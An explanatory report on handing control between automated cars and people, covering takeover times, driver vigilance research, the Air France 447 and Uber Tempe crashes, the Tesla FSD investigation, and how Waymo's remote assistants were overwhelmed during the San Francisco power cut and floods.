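Experiments with distracted drivers often give them 7 seconds to take over, but recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds in the studies that Liang and colleagues list. Those studies differed in their participants, tasks, speeds and criteria for a good takeover. In one, 10 seconds was considered acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. In another, older people said they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

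Liang and colleagues' alternative is the adaptive budget described earlier, which adds a predicted takeover time to a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre and absorbing errors in the prediction. The recommendations they list average 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6 seconds for the buffer, a total of 8.65 seconds, or about 155 metres at 40 mph. The 6-second average reflects what various researchers considered sensible and isn't a measured safety limit. However, one experiment tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, and its drivers needed at least 4 seconds to meet a preset collision rate.

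A fixed time budget can be too short for some drivers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, younger drivers in fog took over in 4.24 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.52. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow drivers, about 12% of these drivers would need more than 7 seconds for their first action, and 3% would need more than 10. With a 10-second budget, 18% would have less than 4 seconds left after that action. The drivers had 20 seconds in the experiment, so they would probably act faster if the danger were obviously close, but a flood that looks like a wet road might not seem like an immediate danger.

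A fixed ten-second minimum, like the one in the UN rules, is defensible as a lower limit that regulators can check, provided that the car can stop by itself when the driver doesn't act. It doesn't justify assuming that the driver will be ready when the time is up. An adaptive time budget addresses this weakness in principle, but the car has to predict the takeover time before it makes the request. Liang and colleagues rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated for this purpose, but sensors for the driver's cognitive state as still emerging. The better-established sensors therefore measure whether the driver's hands and feet are in place, which may happen long before the driver has understood the road.

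The distance available also limits the budget, although the car can lengthen the budget by slowing down when visibility is poor. If the predicted takeover time plus the buffer still exceeds the time available, the car should begin to stop while it asks for help.

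## Why drivers are often not ready

Most takeover experiments measure the driver's response time from the moment the car asks them to take over. If the car fails to recognise a flood, it makes no request, and the driver has to notice both the water and the fact that the car isn't reacting to it. Level 2 allows for such silent failures because the driver is supposed to be watching all the time. At Level 3, they happen whenever the alarm misses a hazard. A warning half a second before the water is hardly better, because a car at 60 km/h has only 8 metres left.

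### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known explanation of why people do badly in this position comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about the operators of automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In an industrial plant, these are mostly faults and other abnormal conditions. In a car whose policy was trained in fair weather, they include the flood. Automation therefore leaves the hardest cases to the operator, while making the operator less able to handle them.

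One reason is lost practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when taking over. The operator also has to take over when something is wrong and the plant is harder to control than usual.

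The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once, such as a driver who looks up from a phone 100 metres before a flood, can use only what they take in at a glance.

People are poor at monitoring something that rarely fails, so designers add an alarm, but someone still has to notice when the alarm doesn't work. The operator can't check the computer's decisions one by one, because the computer makes them faster and from more data than a person can handle. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but a driving policy that steadily keeps its lane into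 floodwater gives the driver no obvious sign that it is failing.

Drivers become less ready to take over as the automation improves, because they get less practice and have less reason to watch. But they also have to step in less often, so better automation doesn't necessarily make driving more dangerous overall. The table uses invented failure rates to show how the two effects could combine for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

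| The car needs the driver once every | Interventions needed per year | Driver fails | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 120 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 miles | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 miles | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6 |

With these figures, making the car ten times better doubles the number of failures, and making it a hundred times better only halves it. Whether real cars pass through this dangerous middle stage depends on how steeply the driver's failure rate rises as the car improves, and there is little evidence on that.

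Most drivers still drive by hand on some trips, so their basic skills probably fade less than a process plant operator's. But a plant operator may have several minutes to work out what is wrong, while a driver may have only seconds. For failures that develop that quickly, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response instead of relying on the operator. The same reasoning supports dropping the driver as the fallback.

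### Vigilance and mode confusion

To support the claim about watching, Bainbridge cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose participants watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that. Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's results don't fully support this, since his participants still caught about three-quarters of the jumps. However, the jumps came every few minutes, and a driver may wait months for the car to miss something dangerous.

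In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision when they supervised the car with their hands off the wheel than when they drove themselves. When driving themselves, most of them acted ahead of the hazard.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or which tasks it has taken on. Some drivers believe the automation is on when it is off. Checks meant to keep drivers involved can contribute to this mistake. One of the Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

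Confusion about the driver's role is common too. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. All three are Level 2 systems. The survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour, but a driver who regards the car as self-driving is likely to expect it to handle the water.

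### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

Misplaced trust means relying on the automation for something it can't do. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) measured its effect on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Volvo drivers supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes and then did not react to an obstacle. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 19% and 39%.

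*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the same drives in more detail. A safety driver in the back seat secretly controlled the car in place of the automation. The car followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h. As it came over a crest, the driver could see a stationary object in the lane about 206 metres ahead, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The Volvo in front then hid the object and swerved aside at the last moment, leaving the test car about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

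The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise the car and had warned them that it had limits, giving objects in the lane as an example. Sixty of the 76 had received detailed classroom training. The car also reminded the drivers to watch the road, and Victor and colleagues found that these reminders worked. Even so, 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Some hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel.

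A driver who is paying attention can watch an obstacle get closer and still not act, because they expect the car to brake. By the time it is obvious that the car isn't braking, it may be too late. At 70 km/h, a car braking very hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 24 metres to stop, so these drivers had less than two seconds to decide once the object reappeared. In a flood, a driver could see the water clearly and lose the same seconds waiting for the car to slow down.

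Pipkorn and colleagues found that all the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car. Drivers gave this rating after they had met the obstacle, so the outcome may have influenced it. Of those who crashed, 70% had also paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half-hour before the obstacle. Where drivers look over a whole trip may therefore help predict who will crash, even if looking at the obstacle at the decisive moment isn't enough to prevent a crash.

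### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied how drivers of Level 2 cars take over in everyday traffic. Their dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance system switched off, with video of the road and records of the pedals, steering and vehicle ahead. They analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and left out turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

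In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median lead was 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so the driver's action will often come just before the disengagement it causes. The 65.6% is therefore not evidence that two-thirds of drivers spotted a danger early. The 0.08 seconds is not a reaction time either, because many of these takeovers had no request from which to measure one.

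The danger often grew after the driver had taken over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. A formula shows how this can happen even though the driver is already braking. If $s$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the rate at which braking reduces that speed, the time to collision (TTC) changes at the rate

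$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

The time left at the current speed starts to increase only when the braking deceleration $b$ is greater than $c^2/s$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the distance to the hazard. The same applies to standing water, so a driver who takes over at 60 km/h, 100 metres from a flood, has to brake harder than about 2.8 m/s² to increase the time left. A light press on the pedal ends the automated driving but doesn't increase it.

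Many of these drivers intervened well. In about three-quarters of the closing cases, the car stopped closing in or the time to collision returned to its earlier level within five seconds. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than Wang and Zhou's model of human braking predicted, which suggests that some of them noticed when the car braked too late. But accounting for this difference improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

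In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, 323 involved a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible in the video but was missing from the recorded sensor data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. In these cases, people took over when the car's representation of the road may have been wrong, though the data don't show which component was at fault.

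The study can't show how often drivers fail to take over, because a driver who never acts may leave no takeover to record. The clips include no video of the driver, so they don't show whether the driver was looking at a phone. Many of the drivers contributed recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and they probably know more about its weaknesses than most car owners do.

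### Air France 447

Professionals can also misread a sudden handoff, even when they have minutes to work out what is wrong. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic with 228 people on board. According to the final report that the BEA, France's air accident investigator, published in 2012, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose.)

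The captain was resting. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot identified the stall. Later, the speed readings fell so low that the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped. It came back when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died.

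The aircraft's computers correctly detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent. Disconnecting the autopilot was defensible without a reliable airspeed, although it gave the crew no time to prepare. The alert was incomplete because no display clearly showed the pilots that the airspeeds disagreed. But the human response was the decisive failure, because the pilots had a stall warning and enough time to act on it.

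This fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The co-pilots had not been trained, for high altitude, to fly the aircraft manually or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Still, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so such a handoff doesn't have to end in an accident.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

All four links failed in the 2018 Uber crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published its final report in 2019. The timeline in that report differs slightly from the one in its preliminary report.

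| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
| 1.2 s | The software determines that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car starts to slow |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

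The car's belief about the pedestrian failed first. The software had five seconds of observations, but it discarded her earlier positions each time her classification changed, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path.

The choice failed because Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator for emergency braking. By a simple calculation that ignores brake lag, firm braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to less than 20 mph. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in experiments.

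The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the collision. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of alertness that comes from watching a system that usually works. The operator should have been watching, but Uber had also made safety depend on sustained monitoring, which people are known to do badly.

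### Tesla's system in poor visibility

The Tempe car was a prototype with a paid operator, but US regulators are now investigating a similar problem in cars that people own. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras. It includes a program that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and warn the driver.

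NHTSA opened an investigation into this program in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, explains that this step must come before the agency can demand a recall. The investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining whether six more are related. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

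NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed so far, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes that followed the same pattern, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update that, by its own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes.

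These findings come from an unfinished investigation, and they cover only crashes. They don't give the system's overall failure rate, because a drive in which it detected fog and warned the driver in time would not be among the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that some crashes are missing, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raised the possibility that drivers did not know that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, the alert depends on the driver looking at the screen. NHTSA also asked about public statements that could lead people to expect too much of FSD, including Elon Musk's reply to a user who asked about texting while using it: "Depending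 on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In an earlier letter, NHTSA had warned Tesla that one of its features could encourage drowsy drivers to use the system.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on driver engagement and the details of each crash. The investigation appears to still be open, and it has not led to a recall.

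### Monitoring the driver

The most common remedy is a camera or steering-wheel sensor that checks whether the driver is paying attention. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither they nor explicit instructions prevented the 21 crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no differently from those who didn't. Monitoring might have made more difference in Tempe, where the operator wasn't looking at the road.

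How the car responds to driver monitoring matters too. One Tesla driver in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. The car beeped, switched off the automation and told the driver to take over, handing control to someone it had just detected as inattentive. If a driver has been looking away for much of the trip, the car would do better to slow down or refuse to continue in heavy rain, well before any handoff is necessary.

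### Practice and shared control

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that isn't possible. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so the training should teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Regular manual driving would keep up drivers' steering and braking skills but wouldn't teach them to recognize when the car is about to fail.

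Some training can teach that. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed how they watched the road before such failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when a failure was unpredictable. All 16 were trained, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the training. The Volvo drivers also had instruction, but many of them still expected the car to act. The difference is likely that DeGuzman's drivers could recognise a particular failure coming, whereas the Volvo drivers had seen the car drive flawlessly for half an hour, which contradicted what they had heard in the classroom. Training for floods might therefore teach drivers to take over when they see cars stopped in heavy rain, without waiting to find out whether their own car reacts.

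Shared control keeps the driver involved all the time, so there is less to hand over. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to share control. In one version, the person drives and the automation takes over only when an eye tracker shows that they are distracted. *Adaptive automation* tested this in a simulator, but each drive lasted less than six minutes and had no other traffic, obstacles or emergencies. The study therefore provides no evidence about how well this would work at a flood.

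Older evidence on sharing tasks with a computer is mixed. Bainbridge cites one study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, an autopilot improved control in a busy cockpit simulator but not in a simple task. This suggests that a computer helps most when the person is overloaded, as a driver at the edge of a flood may well be.

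Designing people out of the task also has a drawback. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes engineers for treating variation in human performance as a defect to control, when procedures, training and automation would rarely work without it. For example, a driver who sees stopped cars might remember that the underpass floods every autumn and turn into a side street. The car may not have that information.

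Brake support is a more modest form of sharing control that could help such drivers. Some cars already have it, and it adds to the driver's braking when that isn't enough to avoid a collision. Wang and Zhou argue that their data are a reason to examine whether drivers need it throughout the seconds after a takeover, when the danger often still grows. At a flood, it could bring the car to a full stop when the driver presses the brake hesitantly, but only if the car has recognised the water.

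## What happens when no driver takes over

If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car has to reach a safe state by itself, as a robotaxi always must. Usually, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and then calls a remote person for help. This can work for a single car, but it is much less reliable when a flood affects hundreds at once.

### From an unanswered request to a stop

On a motorway, the manoeuvre goes roughly like this.

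1. The request goes unanswered for the ten seconds that the UN rules normally allow. A driverless car makes no such request and can start as soon as its software determines that it can't continue.
2. The car slows down, gently if there is room, so that traffic behind it has time to react.
3. It chooses a place to stop, such as its own lane or the hard shoulder.
4. It stops and stays there.
5. It warns other drivers with its hazard lights. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to make this automatic for steering systems that work above 10 km/h.
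6. It calls for help from someone who can decide what happens next.

The third step requires the car to assess its surroundings. Brettin, Salem and colleagues do not count braking without this assessment as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to end up somewhere safe (*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). Some of the same researchers earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, this was unsafe.

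In a "minimal risk manoeuvre", "minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including flooding, local fog and a lost radio connection. They point out that most research doesn't cover what happens after the car stops. Under the EU rule they quote, a fully automated car may leave its stopping place only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone, so a car that stops for a flood could wait for hours.

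### In the lane, on the shoulder or out of the area

The car has three main options, and each can fail.

| Response | Rising water | Fog with traffic behind | Road that fire crews need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Water may reach the car before help does | Drivers behind may see the car too late | The car blocks the road |
| Stop on the shoulder | The edge of the road may flood first | Safer, if the car can get there | The car may block the only way past a traffic jam |
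| Leave the area | Works if a dry route is open | The car has to keep driving with poor visibility | Clears the road, unless traffic has already stopped |

Suppose the water around a stopped car is 10 cm deep and rises by 1 cm a minute. After 20 minutes it is 30 cm deep, which is enough to float some small cars. The water may be deeper on the shoulder than in the lane, because roads usually slope towards the edge to drain rainwater.

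In fog, a car that stops in its lane is in danger of being hit from behind. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who can see 100 metres ahead, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road needs about 119 metres to stop, and would hit the stationary car at almost 50 km/h. At 80 km/h, the same driver would stop with 17 metres to spare. Kröger and Brettin consider the hard shoulder the least risky place to stop on a motorway in most cases.

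A stopped car can also endanger people elsewhere by delaying emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a fire during the city's power cut of December 2025. Dispatchers had twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue and held up a fire crew. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

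If the car can still drive, it can avoid these problems by leaving the area. Engineers call it limping when a car continues slowly with reduced abilities. But if the car is leaving because its policy no longer fits the conditions, it relies on that policy for longer by limping. Kröger and Brettin add that a car with a fault could swerve into a faster lane, and that a car that moves off after standing still for a while can confuse other drivers.

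In brainstorming sessions, the researchers drew a tree of what could happen after each of five causes of a stop. In most cases the car reached its stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in conditions it wasn't designed for. Sometimes the operator would have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

They suggest keeping the car off roads where it could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can drive there normally. This advice is useful for floods. An underpass that is easy to drive through on a dry day is a dangerous place to stop in a cloudburst, so the car should decide whether to enter before it reaches the ramp. Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude many bridges, tunnels and narrow streets.

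### What a remote assistant can do

Once stopped, the car can request help from a person working remotely, sending camera images and information about its condition. The EU rules require a view of both the passengers and the surroundings if the manufacturer's safety plan relies on a remote operator. The remote assistant might confirm that a traffic light is out, choose between manoeuvres the car has proposed, or mark points on a map for it to drive through. The car's software still does the steering and braking.

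In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance in real time. A company can use both remote driving and remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo's staff normally only advise, but some in the United States could prompt a stopped car to move out of its lane at 2 mph. By February 2026, they had done this only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

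Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They respond to individual requests and don't monitor the cars continuously. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) places their four centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. These numbers don't show how busy the assistants are, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help.

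Waymo's median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At the longer delay, a question and its answer spend half a second in transit, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres. Delay matters a great deal in remote driving, and according to research cited by Markey's office, 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. It matters much less when a stationary car sends a question about a traffic light, because the wait for a free assistant is likely to be the larger problem.

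The connection can also fail completely. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and continues with a remote operator's guidance. If the connection drops halfway, the car is left without help in conditions its own system wasn't designed for. They propose allowing remote guidance only where the car can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. By that standard, an operator shouldn't guide a car through floodwater, since a lost connection could leave it stranded there.

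An assistant also sees only what the car's sensors provide, and a camera image of muddy water doesn't show how deep it is. The companies say their cars reject dangerous advice, but this safeguard isn't dependable. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. If the car can't identify the hazard itself, it may have no reason to reject the advice.

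Kröger and Brettin expect remote operators to make mistakes for much the same reason drivers do. After a long quiet period, an operator suddenly has to understand a complicated scene from incomplete data, possibly while supporting several cars. But the operator has an important advantage over a driver who looks up 100 metres before a flood, because the car has usually stopped already.

### The storm of November 2026

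Heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco on the morning of November 18, 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). But Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several of the remaining cars could not get through the flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

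The Waymo car described earlier had stopped on Oak Street by about 10:20, and Barmann mentions reports of several stalled Waymo cars there. Another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo paused its Bay Area service around 11 and hadn't resumed it by 3 p.m.

Stopping was safer than driving into the flood, which the San Antonio car had done. The water was reportedly about three feet deep in part of the Mission District, and firefighters elsewhere rescued two people from stranded cars. But the car on Oak Street would have helped most by moving aside, and to do that it needed either to judge the water better or to have a person judge it.

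### The power cut of December 2025

The power cut eleven months earlier is documented in far more detail. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

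According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and stopped for at least two minutes a total of 1,593 times. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, up to 64 cases according to SFMTA. The 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays as well as waits at dark signals. San Francisco can't see how long each stop lasted because Waymo treats that information as confidential.

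The city recorded some of the effects. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m. and were still asking at 5:55 when a crew would arrive. In the earlier example of rising water, the water around a stopped car would have been more than 30 cm deep by then.

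Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although the confirmation requests were a design choice. Waymo said it had introduced them as a precaution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The precaution became a cause of congestion when it applied to hundreds of cars instead of a few.

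### Why the requests arrive together

Each assistant can serve many cars as long as the cars run into trouble at different times, but in a flood or a power cut, every car in the area meets the same problem within minutes. The event may also damage the systems needed to help them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a power cut knocked out mobile networks.

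An example with invented figures shows how quickly a queue can form. A fleet has 400 cars in a city and 10 assistants, which is close to Waymo's ratio. Each request takes an assistant one minute, so the 10 can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, a car drives for 100 minutes on average between requests, so the fleet makes about four requests a minute and cars rarely wait.

In a storm, each car needs help after 20 minutes of driving. The fleet now generates 20 requests a minute at first, twice what the assistants can handle, and about 80 cars are waiting after ten minutes. The queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $\mu$ the number of answers per minute, $T$ the driving time between requests and $W$ the time from request to answer. When the assistants are fully occupied,

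$$N = \mu\,(T + W), \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{N}{\mu} - T$$

With these figures, $W$ is $400/10 - 20$, or 20 minutes, and half the fleet is stopped. The table compares some changes. Where the assistants can almost keep up, the times account for requests arriving at random.

| Situation | Time from request to answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 minute | 4 |
| Storm | 20 minutes | 200 |
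| Storm, and each answer takes two minutes | 60 minutes | 300 |
| Storm, with twice as many assistants | Under 2 minutes | About 25 |
| Storm, with half the cars parked beforehand | Under 2 minutes | About 15 |

Harder questions make the queue much worse, and judging a flooded street is harder than confirming that a light is out. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis during the power cut, so an assistant may have to free a particular car first. Smith also warned that sorting and assigning requests poorly can create delays that grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain.

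A company that operates in several cities can share its assistants among them, which helps when only one city has a problem. Waymo's assistants already serve its whole fleet, but a backlog still formed in December.

Waymo has since reduced the number of requests its cars send to assistants. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and a company director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there don't need to consult an assistant at dark traffic lights. In the example, this would increase $T$ and could remove the queue without more staff. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests.

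This remedy doesn't work well for floods. A dark traffic light means the same thing at every junction, so one instruction can cover them all. Flooded streets differ in depth, and a street that is passable now may not be in half an hour, so the company can tell its cars that the area is flooding but not that it is safe to proceed.

It is also less certain that a queue held up the cars in November. The passenger who couldn't reach customer support that day guessed that too many others were calling. Fortune (2025) reports that in December another passenger had given up on customer support after about three minutes and gotten out of the car. Customer support is a separate service from remote assistance, so neither account shows how long a car waited for advice.

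### Keeping the fleet out of trouble

Parking cars before a storm works as well as doubling the staff in the example, and it also keeps those cars out of the water. Waymo has done this several times. It paused its Bay Area service on December 25, 2025, because of a flash flood warning that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May 2026, it halted service in Atlanta and several Texas cities. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that an empty Waymo car had got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta the day before. In Texas, the company cited forecasts of severe weather, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

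The timing of a pause makes a large difference. On November 18, Waymo paused service only after cars had got stuck. ABC News reports that Waymo announced its November 23 pause a day ahead, citing forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides. A late pause also takes effect slowly, because cars already on the road need somewhere to go. During the power cut, SFMTA received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

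Closing particular routes disrupts a service less than stopping it entirely. Waymo did this in May 2026, when it halted all freeway trips in the United States while it updated its software for construction zones (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). A company could also close the underpasses and low streets that flood first, but it would need good local maps and a forecast precise enough to identify those streets in time.

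Pauses also deprive people of a way to travel when walking is least pleasant, and some of them will drive themselves through the same storm. To pause less often, a company has to make its cars drive better in bad weather.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares its cars for winter. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Its software learns to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Engineers test extreme cases, such as a loss of traction on ice, on closed tracks. Waymo also simulates rare events, such as a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. It then sets guidelines for when cars may operate in local conditions.

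The account contains no failure rates, so it shows what Waymo tests but not how well the cars perform. It also concerns snow, which usually gives a car earlier warning than deep water does. The most transferable idea is that each car acts as a mobile weather station and shares its data with the rest of the city's fleet. If the first car to reach a flooded street recognises the water, it could keep hundreds of others away.

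### The dispute over Level 3

At Level 3, the fallback is a driver in the car rather than a remote assistant. The case for skipping this level rests largely on experiments in which some drivers responded badly or not at all. Because of such drivers, the car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre anyway. The argument is that if this manoeuvre is good enough to use when the driver is asleep, the car doesn't need the driver in an emergency, and that a driver who may be asleep is a poor substitute if it isn't.

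Supporters of Level 3 can reply that a good stop is the hardest part to guarantee, as Kröger and Brettin's cases suggest. A system with a driver can start with simple motorway traffic, where most handoffs are planned and allow plenty of time. The car also doesn't need a mobile connection to reach the driver or have to wait in a queue for help. If a carmaker sold 100,000 private cars that couldn't fall back on a driver, and a tenth of them were on the road at once, it would need about 230 remote assistants on duty to match Waymo's ratio.

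Cars that skip Level 3 also still depend on people. Smith argues that if a car waiting for remote assistance pauses in an active lane in a way no human driver would, Level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. In San Francisco, firefighters and police officers dealt with some of the stopped cars. After a city hearing on the power cut, the county transportation authority, SFCTA, recorded that officials and Waymo agreed that removing disabled cars relied too much on first responders.

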